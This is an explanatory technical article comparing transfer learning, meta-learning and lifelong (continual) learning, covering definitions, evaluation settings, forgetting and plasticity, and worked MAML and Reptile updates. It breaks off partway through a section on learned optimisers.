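# Meta-learning and lifelong learning: how they differ and how to test for each

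## What transfer learning, meta-learning and lifelong learning each ask of a system

Engineers usually train a machine-learning system on data for a single problem and start from scratch on the next one. Transfer learning, meta-learning and lifelong learning all use earlier experience to help with later problems. In transfer learning, a system uses what it learned on one task or dataset to do better on another. In meta-learning, or "learning to learn", a system trains over many separate learning problems so that the learning procedure itself improves. In lifelong learning, which much of the literature calls continual learning, a system learns from a changing sequence of tasks while keeping and building on what it learned before.

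Transfer learning, meta-learning and lifelong learning are easy to confuse because each can produce a system that learns a new task quickly. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) concede in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* that it is often hard to separate meta-learning from normal learning. Testers still have to distinguish the three, because a procedure that suits one can invalidate a test of another. For example, wiping a system's memory between tasks is normal practice with a meta-learner, but in a test of lifelong learning it erases the accumulated learning that the test is meant to measure.

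### A classifier that meets new alphabets

Suppose a program that names handwritten characters is given five labelled drawings of each letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, such as Georgian, and must then name the letters in new drawings. Learning to read Georgian letters is one task. *Sharing to Learn and Learning to Share* (Upadhyay, Saini and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a dataset together with a loss function, which gives a higher number the worse the predictions are. The program learns from the labelled drawings, called the support set, and is tested on the new drawings, called the query set. An episode runs from the program's starting state, through learning from the support set, to its score on the query set.

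Many meta-learning papers use "task" for what others call an episode. Son, Lee and Kim (2023) chose "episode" in *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning* because continual-learning researchers already use "task" for one stretch of a longer sequence.

A task distribution is the population of alphabets that might turn up, together with how often each one does. The tasks need something in common, or practice on some of them cannot help with the rest. Alphabets have a lot in common, since people draw them all with pen strokes and a letter remains the same letter when it is slightly larger or tilted. The survey *Meta-Learning* (2018) describes the opposite extreme, a new task made of random noise, where prior experience is no use. For tasks that do have something in common, Baxter's *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (posted online in 2020) gives a bound on how many tasks,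 and how many examples of each, a learner needs before a family of candidate solutions that works on all the training tasks will probably work on a new one, provided the new task comes from the same distribution.

Learning in this setting can happen at two speeds. The faster inner loop runs within one episode, as the program goes from a handful of drawings to a working Georgian classifier. The slower outer loop runs across episodes and changes how the inner loop learns. After each practice alphabet, it uses the query score to adjust the program so that it learns later alphabets better. Researchers call this phase meta-training and follow it with a meta-test on held-out alphabets. The inner loop does not have to change the network's weights, the connection strengths that ordinary training sets. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes earlier recurrent networks that, after initial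 training, could improve on new tasks through changes in their internal activity while their weights stayed constant.

A system's carried state is everything it keeps from one task to the next, which can include weights, stored drawings, written notes and text still in its input. A reset returns the system to its starting state, so when the Armenian alphabet follows the Georgian one, the system keeps nothing from Georgian. An evaluator can test the system on the same alphabets with and without resets between them. The gain is the system's score with carried state minus its score with resets.

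### The three objectives side by side

Let θ be the state of the system, S a support set and Q a query set. L(θ, Q) is the system's average loss on Q when it is in state θ. A(θ, S; ω) is the state the system reaches after starting from θ and learning from S. The symbol ω covers every part of the learning process that someone could set or train, such as the learning rate or the update rule.

| | Quantity to make small | Data | Between tasks |
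|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | L(A(θ₀, S; ω), Q) on one target task, with θ₀ given | A source dataset, then the target's support set | One handover, from source to target |
| Meta-learning | The average of L(A(θ₀, S; ω), Q) over tasks from a distribution, by changing ω | Many episodes | Reset to θ₀ |
| Lifelong learning | At each stage k, the average of L(θₖ, Qⱼ) over tasks j = 1 to k, where θₖ = A(θₖ₋₁, Sₖ; ω) | A sequence whose distribution shifts | No reset |

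In transfer learning, an engineer might get θ₀ by training a network in the ordinary way on a large collection of Latin and Cyrillic letters, then train it a little further on the Georgian support set. In *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) distinguish this from meta-learning because the starting knowledge comes from plain training on the source task, and no outer objective measures how useful it will be later. That knowledge can even harm performance on the new task. Upadhyay and colleagues call this negative transfer and attribute it to tasks, sometimes closely related ones, that have contradictory requirements.

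Meta-learning optimises for that later usefulness. The training signal is the query loss after learning, averaged over alphabets, so a change to ω counts as an improvement only if the program then learns alphabets better. Depending on the method, ω may contain only a learning rate, the starting weights θ₀ (as in the well-known method MAML), or the whole learning procedure.

Binz and colleagues give the example of a biologist who measures three insects of a new species at 16, 12 and 15 cm and wants to predict the length of the next. The three average 14.3 cm. But if species averages cluster around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their own species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the best forecast is about 13.8 cm, because it also takes the typical species into account. No number of measurements of this one species would reveal the 10 cm, which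 is a fact about the task distribution. A recurrent network trained across many such species learns this average, and its forecasts come close to the exact Bayesian answer. Binz and colleagues note that before this training the network is strictly speaking not a learning algorithm, because more data does not improve its predictions.

Meta-learning resets θ between episodes. Meta-training updates ω from episode to episode, which is its purpose. At meta-test, ω is fixed and θ is still reset, so what the system learns from Georgian cannot help it with Armenian. A procedure tuned on too few alphabets may also work only on those alphabets, a failure that Hospedales and colleagues call meta-overfitting.

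In lifelong learning, the program starts each task in the state the last one left it in, and it must still be able to read Georgian after learning Armenian and Tibetan. The sequence is also non-stationary, so the program might be given European scripts for a long while and then only South Asian ones. The table's average applies at every stage, although Son and colleagues' primary measure is the final model's score on test examples from all the tasks. These averages depend on forward transfer, which is the effect of earlier alphabets on learning later ones, and backward transfer, which is the effect of later alphabets on performance on earlier ones.

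There must also be a limit on memory or computation. Otherwise, a program could solve the problem trivially by storing every drawing and retraining from scratch whenever a new one arrived. Dey, Geisa and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, rule this out by requiring that the resources used to learn from n examples grow more slowly than n². Retraining on everything after every example takes 1 + 2 + … + n steps, roughly n²/2, so it fails the requirement. They add that many published continual-learning algorithms also fail it.

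In most lifelong-learning methods the engineer sets ω, so they are not meta-learning methods, though researchers have combined the two in several ways. Multi-task training, which is closely related to all three, trains one system on several tasks at once so that each task benefits from what the others share. It is meant for a fixed list of known tasks, whereas meta-learning is usually meant for new ones.

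### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

A system that carries state forward from one task to the next can lose what it learned earlier. Suppose the program learns Georgian and then trains on Armenian alone. Both alphabets use the same weights, and training adjusts those weights to reduce the Armenian loss. Because the data contains no Georgian drawings, the loss doesn't measure the damage to Georgian, and accuracy on it can collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Son and colleagues describe a rudimentary benchmark for it, which splits the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset into five tasks of two digits each, presented in sequence. Plain gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the current loss, consistently overwrites what the network had learned about the earlier pairs.

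Plasticity is the ability to keep learning new things after extensive training. A system can lose plasticity without forgetting anything. It may need far more practice on the fortieth alphabet than on the fourth, or never reach the same accuracy, while its accuracy on the early alphabets doesn't drop. Fixing one problem can make the other worse. Freezing every weight after the system learns Georgian would preserve its Georgian perfectly, but leave no way to store Armenian in the weights. For the same reason, a program that hardly learns can get a misleadingly good forgetting score. Son and colleagues mention the extreme case of a task that can't show any forgetting because accuracy on it was zero to begin with.

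### Where the terms came from

Hospedales and colleagues date the first appearance of meta-learning in the literature to 1987, the year of Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis. In the thesis, Schmidhuber argued that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. Schmidhuber (2020) recalls in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* that his method applied genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by variation and selection, to itself. It bred better versions of genetic programming, with further levels on top.

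"Continual learning" originally meant accumulating skills, and Ring's (1994) definition does not mention forgetting. *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments* defined it as the "constant development of complex behaviors with no final end in mind", with each new skill building on existing ones.

In *Lifelong Learning*, Thrun (1995) describes a learner that faces a stream of tasks, such as a mobile robot that must recognise one object after another in order to fetch them. What the robot has learned about how objects look when they turn or move should reduce the number of images it needs for the next object. In Thrun's object-recognition experiments, every lifelong method generalised more accurately from scarce data than comparable methods that learned each task alone. Thrun assumed that all data from earlier tasks stayed available, which makes forgetting much less of a problem. The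 paper calls this earlier data "support sets", a term that now means the examples of the new task.

Thrun also described lifelong learning as having a base level, which learns a function, and a meta-level, which learns what kinds of function to consider. So in 1995 lifelong learning was a setting for meta-learning. The 1998 book *Learning to Learn*, which Thrun edited with Lorien Pratt, has the same overlap, since it includes his chapter *Lifelong Learning Algorithms*. By then, Schmidhuber had proposed an agent that modified its own learning rules over a single life with no reset, so it did meta-learning in a lifelong learning setting.

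### One behaviour, several possible causes

Definitions from that period treated learning to learn as an effect. Hospedales and colleagues paraphrase Thrun as saying that it occurs when performance on tasks from some family improves with the number of tasks seen. *Learning to reinforcement learn* takes a similar definition from Thrun and Pratt, in which the agent improves faster on each new task, on average, than it did on past ones. *Meta-Learning* applies the term more broadly, to any learning based on experience with other tasks.

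If meta-learning is defined by its effect, as Thrun defines it, then observing whether a system gets faster at learning is enough to tell whether it meta-learns. Hospedales and colleagues object that this definition also covers transfer and multi-task learning, and they reserve the term for systems trained end to end on an explicit outer objective. Schmidhuber's definition is stricter still and requires a learner that can rewrite its own learning algorithm. For an evaluator, the definition used by Hospedales and colleagues is the practical one because it separates fast adaptation, which is a behaviour, from meta-learning, which is one way of producing it.

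Ordinary pretraining can also help a system learn new tasks faster. Schmidhuber points out that a standard feedforward network learns new images faster after training on other sets of images, and complains that people confuse this with meta-learning. Joint training can have the same effect. Baxter's 1995 doctoral thesis, *Learning Internal Representations* (posted online in 2019), uses handwritten characters as an example. Learning n characters together can cut the examples needed for each by up to a factor of n, if most of the difficulty is in learning the representation they share. With enough characters, that representation will also work well for learning new ones. This doesn't require an outer loop that practises learning new characters.

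Plain sequential training can have the same result. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a standard image network learned a series of classification tasks. From the fourth task onwards, accuracy on each new task was higher than on the one before, and later tasks were easier both to learn and to relearn. The paper calls this meta-learning, and it meets the 1998 definition, though the network's training objective did not reward faster learning.

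If the alphabet program recognizes Georgian letters with 90% accuracy after seeing five drawings of each, there are several possible explanations. Its makers may have meta-trained it on episodes of exactly this form. It may have a good general representation of pen strokes, or it may have learned thirty alphabets in turn and retained what it learned. Or its training data may have included Georgian.

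Comparing its accuracy with that of a rival program does not narrow this down much. Dey and colleagues list three reasons why one learner may beat another on a new kind of data: better built-in assumptions, better use of the target task's own data, or better use of data from elsewhere. Only the last is transfer. They would rather compare each algorithm with itself, and they say that a system has learned by transfer when

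R(target data only) − R(source and target data) ≥ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

R is the expected loss on the target task, ε is the improvement required, and δ is the tolerated chance of falling short. Suppose one program scores 90% on Georgian with its earlier training and 88% without it, while another scores 80% with and 40% without. The first program reads Georgian better, but its earlier training adds only 2 percentage points to its score, compared with 40 for the second.

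Dey and colleagues use the same inequality for few-shot learning, which they place under meta-learning, and they note that few-shot learning is then the same as transfer. A large difference in this comparison shows that earlier experience helped, but not whether an outer loop shaped the way the program learns or pretraining left useful features behind. To find that out, an evaluator needs the training history or an experiment that changes it.

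## How to tell which kind of learner a system is

A good score on a new alphabet does not identify the kind of learner that earned it, but a description of how its makers trained and tested it usually does. An evaluator can place most systems by answering six questions in order:

1. What changes while the system learns one task? This could be every weight in a network, only its top layers, the activity inside a recurrent network, or just the text in the input.
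2. What changes from one task to the next? If nothing does, the system learns each task separately. Otherwise the change may be to the model (what the system knows, or θ), to the learning procedure (how it learns, or ω), or to both.
3. Does each level receive a fixed set or a stream? A learner can go back over a set as often as it likes, but it gets each item of a stream once, in order. Within a task the items are examples, and across tasks they are episodes.
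4. Is the stream stationary? It is if the thousandth item comes from the same population as the first.
5. What does a reset erase, and when does it happen?
6. Does the final test score a model or a learning procedure? If the test opens with unlabelled Georgian letters that the system should already know, it scores a model. If it opens with five labelled drawings of each letter in a new alphabet, it scores a learning procedure.

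How a system learns can differ between training and use, so an evaluator should say which phase they are describing. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, trained extensively and then played with its policy fixed, so it learned nothing during a match. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix" and trace it to the backgammon program TD-Gammon.

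It can be hard to tell whether a stream is stationary, particularly when it is short. Five European alphabets in a row might be the start of a shift or just chance. When the data is inconclusive, Son and colleagues suggest looking at how the researchers evaluate the system.

Many continual-learning methods rely on being told where one task ends and the next begins, for instance to send each input to a component that handles only one task. If an evaluator withholds the task labels from such a method, the test measures its dependence on labels as well as its forgetting.

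### Where the stream is

Son and colleagues sort learning settings by the data each loop receives. The table shows their comparison and the usual test in each setting.

| Setting | Inner-loop data | Outer-loop data | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline learning | Set of examples | None | Trained model, on held-out examples |
| Online learning | Stream of examples | None | Model, on each example just before learning from it |
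| Online continual learning | Non-stationary stream of examples | None | Final model, on all tasks |
| Offline continual learning | Non-stationary stream of tasks | None | Final model, on all tasks |
| Continual bi-level learning | Non-stationary stream of tasks | None | Final model, on all tasks |
| Meta-learning | Set of examples | Set of episodes | Learning procedure, on new episodes |
| Meta-online learning | Stream of examples | Set of episodes | Learning procedure, on new streams |
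| Meta-continual learning | Non-stationary stream of examples | Set of episodes | Learning procedure, on new streams, with a test after each |
| Online meta-learning | Set of examples | Stream of episodes | Learning procedure, on each episode as it arrives |
| Continual meta-learning | Set of examples | Non-stationary stream of episodes | Learning procedure, on separate episodes similar to those in the stream |

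"Offline" means only that the learner has a task's whole training set at once. In offline continual learning, the alphabet program gets all the Georgian drawings together and then all the Armenian ones, while in online continual learning, it gets one drawing at a time.

Ordinary meta-learning uses separate sets of tasks for meta-training and meta-testing. Omniglot, a standard benchmark of handwritten characters, has 1,623 character classes. Researchers build meta-training episodes from 963 of them and meta-test episodes from the other 660, so merely memorising the training characters would not help a program at meta-test.

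In meta-continual learning, an episode is an entire stream. The program might learn Georgian, Armenian and Tibetan in turn and then be tested on all three. The outer loop uses the test loss to adjust the learning procedure, resets the model and picks another sequence. Forgetting Georgian while learning Tibetan raises the test loss, so training pushes the procedure towards forgetting less. At meta-test, the program learns sequences of alphabets that weren't used in meta-training.

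Son and colleagues compare this arrangement to evolution. Each lifetime is a continual-learning episode, and evolution is the outer loop that shaped how well animals learn things in sequence. They point out that people learn faces and languages easily but struggle to memorise random digits, which fits the idea that evolution tuned human learning to what mattered for survival and reproduction. People also get better at learning during their lives, so the full analogy has three loops, with evolution outermost. The analogy is loose in one respect, because evolution cannot sample an earlier environment again. Its outer loop receives a stream of episodes, whereas meta-continual learning assumes a set.

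In online meta-learning and continual meta-learning, the stream is in the outer loop. The alphabets arrive one after another, and the program learns each from a complete support set and updates its learning procedure after each. It then resets the model but keeps the updated procedure for the next alphabet. Online meta-learning assumes a stationary stream and has no separate meta-test. Its score is how well the program learns each new alphabet. Later alphabets may be easier to learn, as a student might find the tenth topic in mathematics easier than the first.

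In continual meta-learning, the stream of tasks shifts, and the risk is that the program will forget how to learn. Suppose it trained on European scripts and then on South Asian ones. The tester now gives it a European script with a fresh support set and scores it after it has learned from that set. A continual learner would get no support set, because its test measures what it still remembers. A continual meta-learner may have forgotten every European letter and still do well if it relearns them quickly, which is why some researchers call the setting "faster remembering".

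Continual bi-level learning uses the same data as offline continual learning, so an evaluator can't distinguish them by the data alone. In continual bi-level learning, the learning procedure also changes during the sequence of tasks. La-MAML, for example, uses stored examples from earlier tasks to adjust a separate learning rate for each weight. But there is no meta-training phase or meta-test, and only the final model is scored. A high score doesn't show that the procedure improved, since a fixed procedure could have produced an equally good model.

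The abbreviation "OML" has two meanings. Son and colleagues use it for online meta-learning, the setting in which episodes arrive in a stream. It can also stand for online-aware meta-learning, a method for meta-continual learning, in which the stream is inside each episode. That method updates only the top layers of the network in the inner loop and leaves the lower layers to the outer loop. A reader can tell which meaning a paper intends by checking which loop has the stream.

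### Five systems, step by step

An engineer takes a network that someone pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tunes it on Georgian. Vettoruzzo, Bouguelia and colleagues (2023), in *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning*, write one step of fine-tuning as

φ ← θ − α∇L(θ, D)

where θ is the pretrained weights, D the Georgian training data, α the learning rate and φ the weights after the step. So the weights change within the task. For Armenian the engineer goes back to θ and starts again, which means that nothing passes from Georgian to Armenian and there is no outer loop. The test scores a model. This is offline learning, with transfer from the pretraining data.

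If the engineer skips the reset and trains on Armenian starting from φ, the same network with the same update rule is an offline continual learner. Language model developers routinely do something similar when they put a model through several rounds of training after pretraining. Each round can degrade what the model learned in earlier rounds. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats that whole pipeline as a continual-learning problem.

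MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) also changes the weights by gradient descent within a task, and starts every task from the same weights θ₀. During meta-training, however, an outer loop adjusts θ₀ so that a few gradient steps from it give a low query loss. The outer loop can sample repeatedly from a set of episodes, and Vettoruzzo and colleagues note that researchers usually assume training and test tasks are independent draws from one distribution. The test measures how well a learning procedure works on new alphabets, so this is meta-learning. During the test, θ₀ is fixed and MAML runs the same kind of update as the fine-tuned network, so someone who watched only the test could not tell them apart.

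A replay-based continual learner, such as Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), carries its weights and a buffer of stored examples from one alphabet to the next. When GEM trains on Tibetan, it checks each proposed weight change against stored Georgian and Armenian drawings and alters any change that would increase its error on them. GEM counts as a continual learner because it is never reset, its update rule stays as its designers wrote it, and the test scores the final model on every alphabet. An evaluator who wants a reset version for comparison has to empty the buffer as well as restore the weights. The buffer also keeps part of the stream available all at once, so the larger it gets, the closer the system comes to retraining on everything.

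Follow the Meta-Leader (FTML) is MAML on a stream of tasks. After u episodes, it looks for the starting weights that would have worked best on all of them so far:

θ₀ after u episodes = the θ₀ that minimises Σᵢ L(A(θ₀, Sᵢ), Qᵢ), for i = 1 to u

As before, A(θ₀, Sᵢ) is the state after learning from support set i, here by gradient descent. The weights move away from the current θ₀ within an alphabet, then return to the updated θ₀ for the next one. θ₀ itself never resets. This is online meta-learning, because the outer loop receives a stream and the system is tested on each new episode. FTML stores every past episode and samples from all of them, so Son and colleagues describe it as replay with an unlimited buffer. It has little opportunity to forget how to learn, so a good score on old kinds of alphabet would be weak evidence that it could still learn them without the stored episodes. A later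 method, MOML, keeps only the previous episode's outer-loop gradient and a running average of the starting weights.

A language model that has frozen weights and writes notes to itself is harder to classify. Within a task, its context changes and it may write new notes. The context disappears when the session ends, but the notes stay. Tasks arrive in a stream that is probably not stationary, since users' needs change.

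If learned ability can only be in the weights, this system learns nothing after release. Hou and colleagues regard that as an unnecessary assumption of classical continual learning. They count a change after deployment as learning if it persists. Searching longer or sampling several answers may improve the reply to one query, but it usually leaves the system unchanged afterwards, whereas a stored note can affect later behaviour. By this criterion, the model is a continual learner only in combination with its notes, so an evaluator has to say whether the notes are part of the system under test.

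The content of the notes matters too. Hou and colleagues divide the components around a model into memory (stored information), skills (procedures the model can call, such as pieces of code) and protocols (the rules and prompts that govern how the model works). A note recording the shape of a Georgian letter adds to what the system knows, while an instruction to compare easily confused letters first changes how it learns the next alphabet. If the notes contain both kinds of material and the test grades only the answers at the end, the closest match in the table is continual bi-level learning. If someone deletes the notes between tasks, only in-context learning is left.

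### What counts as learning to learn

Researchers who agree on all six answers can still disagree about what to call the system. *Learning to Learn* (Thrun and Pratt, 1998) defines learning to learn by its effect, so the replay-based learner qualifies if it learns its fortieth alphabet better than its fourth.

In 1995, Thrun set out a good argument for a definition this broad. Data alone never determines what a learner should predict about new cases, so every learner relies on assumptions, which Thrun calls its bias. A learner can get better at learning from one task to the next only if its bias changes. Thrun describes this as a choice between families of candidate functions. The best family contains every function that the tasks might require and as little else as possible, and earlier tasks provide evidence about which family that is. On this view, it doesn't matter whether an outer loop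 or plain sequential training changed the bias.

The episodic definition, which Hospedales and colleagues use, does make that distinction because it requires an explicit outer objective. It does not require many tasks, since they allow all the episodes to come from a single task by splitting its data in different ways. Thrun and Pratt's definition requires many tasks but no particular objective, so each definition admits systems that the other excludes.

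Binz and colleagues use an intermediate definition from Schaul and Schmidhuber (2010), in which a meta-learning algorithm uses experience to change some aspect of a learning algorithm so that it learns better from further experience. Whether a plain lifelong learner meets this definition depends on whether its starting weights count as part of the learning algorithm. The weights it carries from Georgian into Armenian are both its model of Georgian and its starting point for Armenian. MAML's outer loop learns starting weights, and Binz and colleagues list them among the things a system can meta-learn. If they count, a lifelong learner whose starting points keep improving is a meta-learner. Under the episodic definition, it isn't one unless some objective rewarded the weights for being a good place to start.

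One of Thrun's methods from 1995 is near the boundary between lifelong learning and meta-learning. It trains a network to judge whether two images show the same object, using pairs from objects that the system met earlier. To recognise a new object, the system compares each new image with the examples it has. Thrun presents this as lifelong learning with a meta-level strategy. But each training pair works like a tiny episode, with one image to learn from and one as the test, which is close to what Hospedales and colleagues require for meta-learning.

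Whether a system meets Thrun and Pratt's definition also depends on which paraphrase is used. Suppose a program starts each new alphabet at a higher accuracy but then improves no faster than before. It qualifies under Hospedales and colleagues' wording but not under the wording in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, which requires faster improvement.

Some of the disagreement is about purpose. Binz and colleagues distinguish between using meta-learning to study how people improve their learning abilities over time and using it to construct learning algorithms with certain properties. Thrun and Pratt's definition suits the first use, and the episodic definition suits the second. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by reporting the effect and the training history separately, for example "accuracy after five drawings rose over forty alphabets" and "no outer objective rewarded this".

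### Agents that never stop learning

Researchers also define continual learning in different ways. Son and colleagues define it as learning from a non-stationary stream of data. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, base their definition on how the best agents behave. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. They call a reinforcement-learning problem continual if all of the best agents for it keep learning forever.

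To make "go on learning" exact, they start from a basis B, which is a set of fixed behaviours. B might contain every policy that a certain neural network can represent, one for each setting of its weights. Learning then means switching between members of B in response to experience. An agent λ stops learning if, after some possible history h, it behaves like one member b of the basis from then on:

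λ(hh′) = b(hh′) for every possible continuation h′

An agent is a continual learning agent, relative to a set B, if it never stops switching between members of B. A problem is continual if every optimal agent available to the designer is a continual learning agent.

Abel and colleagues give the example of ten small grid worlds that share a layout of positions but differ in their walls and rewards. At each step there is a 0.001 probability that the environment switches to another world, and the agent receives no signal when this happens. Each world has its own best policy, so any agent that settles on one policy will do badly after a switch. They compared two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. One kept its step size at 0.1, and the other shrank it towards zero and so gradually stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned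 more reward on average, a result they call unsurprising.

This definition and the one based on data can classify the same problem differently. Abel and colleagues note that a shifting stream of labelled images is not a continual problem if the basis contains one classifier that is optimal throughout, because the best agent can find that classifier and stop searching. The split version of MNIST that researchers use to demonstrate forgetting would probably not count as continual, since one network can learn to name all ten digits. Behdin and colleagues similarly distinguish continual learning problems from continual learning methods. Forgetting and loss of plasticity are difficulties with neural networks and don't make a problem continual. A checkers program that has solved the game doesn't need to keep learning, however much its opponents vary.

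Cursor Tab, by contrast, is a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from users' reactions to its suggestions, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. Its developers reported that it made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Those figures suggest that the training worked, but they don't show how much worse the system would have done if it had trained in the same way and then stopped.

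The verdict also depends on the choice of basis. Abel and colleagues prove that, outside a special case, some other basis will turn a continual problem into one that isn't. They argue that any definition involving learning and convergence needs such a reference point, and that in practice the architecture and available computing power limit the choice. For an evaluator, choosing a basis largely means deciding what counts as a change in the system. Suppose a lab meta-trains a recurrent network, freezes its weights and puts it in the ten switching worlds. If the basis consists of fixed rules from the current observation to an action, the network can keep moving between rules as its internal activity changes, so it counts as a continual learner. If the basis consists of recurrent networks with fixed weights, the network is already in the basis and counts as having stopped learning before the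 test began. The verdict on the language model with notes likewise depends on whether the basis treats the notes as part of what can change.

Abel and colleagues show that, even with an agreed basis, no general procedure can decide whether a given agent will ever stop adapting. A finite test can show only that the system was still adapting when the test ended.

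## How learned initialisations and learned optimisers are trained

The symbol ω stands for the part of the learning process that meta-training changes. In MAML and Reptile, ω is only the starting weights θ₀, and the inner loop is ordinary gradient descent. In a learned optimiser, ω is a small neural network that turns gradients into weight changes, and each task usually starts from fresh random weights. Researchers have also meta-trained reinforcement learning rules that determine both how an agent updates its weights and what it learns to predict.

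### One outer-loop update of MAML

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML as a way to train a model to be easy to fine-tune. Suppose the alphabet program is partway through meta-training. MAML samples a batch of practice alphabets. For each alphabet i, it takes an ordinary fine-tuning step of size α on the support set Sᵢ:

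θᵢ′ = θ₀ − α∇L(θ₀, Sᵢ)

Each alphabet now has its own adapted weights θᵢ′. MAML measures their loss on the query set Qᵢ and adds up the losses for the whole batch. It then changes the shared starting weights to reduce that total, with an outer step size β:

θ₀ ← θ₀ − β Σᵢ ∂L(θᵢ′, Qᵢ)/∂θ₀

After this update it discards the adapted weights and samples another batch.

Second derivatives appear because MAML measures the loss at θᵢ′ but has to work out how that loss depends on θ₀. Moving θ₀ a little has two effects on θᵢ′. It shifts the point from which the inner step begins, and it also changes the gradient that the inner step follows. The Hessian Hᵢ, the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss at θ₀, describes how that gradient changes. By the chain rule,

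∂L(θᵢ′, Qᵢ)/∂θ₀ = (I − αHᵢ) ∇L(θᵢ′, Qᵢ)

where I is the identity matrix. For a network with a million weights, Hᵢ would have a trillion entries. MAML never has to write it out, because it only needs the product of Hᵢ and one vector, which costs an additional backward pass through the network.

Each inner step adds another factor of the form (I − αH), so MAML takes a lot of computation when a task needs a long inner loop. In reinforcement learning it also needs more experience, because the agent collects trajectories to compute the inner step and then has to act again with its adapted policy to evaluate it.

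Finn and colleagues also describe MAML as learning features that suit many tasks. Testing whether these features explain most of its success requires separate experiments.

### Reptile's shortcut

First-order MAML saves computation by dropping the Hessian, treating (I − αHᵢ) as the identity. The outer loop then uses the query gradient at the adapted weights as if it were the gradient at θ₀. This worked nearly as well as full MAML on Mini-ImageNet, a standard few-shot image benchmark.

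Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, simplified the procedure further with Reptile. It samples a task, trains on it for k ordinary gradient steps to reach weights θ̃, and moves the starting weights part of the way towards them:

θ₀ ← θ₀ + ε(θ̃ − θ₀)

Reptile needs no second derivatives and no split between support and query sets. It is surprising that it meta-learns at all, because it looks so much like ordinary training on a mixture of tasks. With only one inner gradient step per task (k = 1), it does not meta-learn, because the average update is exactly a gradient step on the average loss over tasks, which is joint training.

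With more inner steps, the update also increases the agreement between gradients computed on different batches of the same task. Nichol and colleagues showed this by expanding the expected updates of MAML, first-order MAML and Reptile for small step sizes. Each expansion contains this agreement term and a term that reduces the average loss over tasks, as joint training does. When the gradients point in similar directions, a step that helps with one batch of Georgian drawings also helps with the next, so the program generalises from fewer examples. In the simplest case, with two batches per task, the weight on agreement relative to the weight on average loss is 2α for MAML, α for first-order MAML and α/2 for Reptile. This relative weight grows with the number of inner steps for all three.

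Nichol and colleagues use sine waves to show how Reptile differs from joint training. Each task is a wave with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5 and a random phase, and the learner sees ten points on it. Averaged over all phases, the waves cancel out, so joint training can do no better than predict zero everywhere. A network trained with Reptile also predicts roughly zero at the start of a task, but after 32 gradient steps on the ten points it closely matches the whole wave, including the parts between the points.

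### Two tasks and one weight

As a simple example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and there are two tasks. The shallow task has loss ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and the steep task has loss 2(θ − 10)², which is lowest at θ = 10. The inner loop takes one gradient step of size 0.2. Both losses are known exactly, so the example doesn't need separate support and query sets.

Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses with no adaptation. The gradients are θ and 4(θ − 10), which cancel at θ = 8. The solution is close to 10 because an error on the steep task increases the loss more than an equal error on the other task.

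Now let MAML make one outer update from θ = 8, with β = 0.5:

1. The inner step on the shallow task goes from 8 to 8 − 0.2 × 8 = 6.4. On the steep task it goes from 8 to 8 − 0.2 × (−8) = 9.6.
2. The gradients at these adapted weights are 6.4 and −1.6.
3. The second derivatives are 1 and 4, so the factors 1 − αH are 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying gives 5.12 and −0.32, which sum to 4.8.
4. The starting weight moves to 8 − 0.5 × 4.8 = 5.6.

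This update lowers the total loss after adaptation from 20.8 to about 11.6 but raises the total loss before adaptation from 40 to about 54.4. MAML's objective includes only the loss after adaptation, so it does not penalise this rise.

To find where the updates end up, note that one inner step multiplies the distance from the shallow task's minimum by 0.8 and the distance from the steep task's minimum by 0.2. The total loss after adaptation is therefore

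½(0.8θ)² + 2(0.2(θ − 10))² = 0.32θ² + 0.08(θ − 10)²

and it is lowest at θ = 2. The steep task has large gradients, so a single step removes 80% of the error even from far away. The shallow task gets much less help from the inner loop and needs a starting point close to its own minimum.

| Method | Starting weight | Total loss before adaptation | Total loss after one step on each task separately |
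|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, or Reptile with one inner step | 8 | 40 | 20.8 |
| First-order MAML | 5 | 62.5 | 10 |
| MAML | 2 | 130 | 6.4 |

First-order MAML stops at 5 because it ignores the factors 0.8 and 0.2, and the two tasks differ a lot in curvature. Reptile's result depends on the number of inner-loop steps. It settles at about 7.3 with two steps and approaches 5, midway between the two solutions, as the number of steps grows. Nichol and colleagues give a similar explanation, which they call informal, in which Reptile moves toward a point close to the solutions of every task.

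The starting weights from joint training score much better before any adaptation (40 against 130), but worse after one step of adaptation.

The 6.4 also depends on resetting θ to 2 before each task, so that neither adapted copy has to handle the other task. Suppose instead that the system learns the shallow task and then the steep task without a reset. The step on the shallow task takes θ from 2 to 1.6, where the loss on that task is 1.28. The step on the steep task then takes θ from 1.6 to 8.32, and the loss on the shallow task rises to about 34.6. MAML's objective does not penalise this forgetting, because the outer loop evaluates each adapted weight once, on its own task, and then discards it. Penalising it would require an outer objective that evaluates whole sequences of tasks, as in meta-continual learning.

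### Learning the update rule itself

MAML keeps gradient descent as its inner loop, so when it meets a task unlike any it trained on, it still has a sensible learning algorithm to fall back on. A learned optimiser replaces that algorithm. In Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, the usual update gives way to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + gₜ

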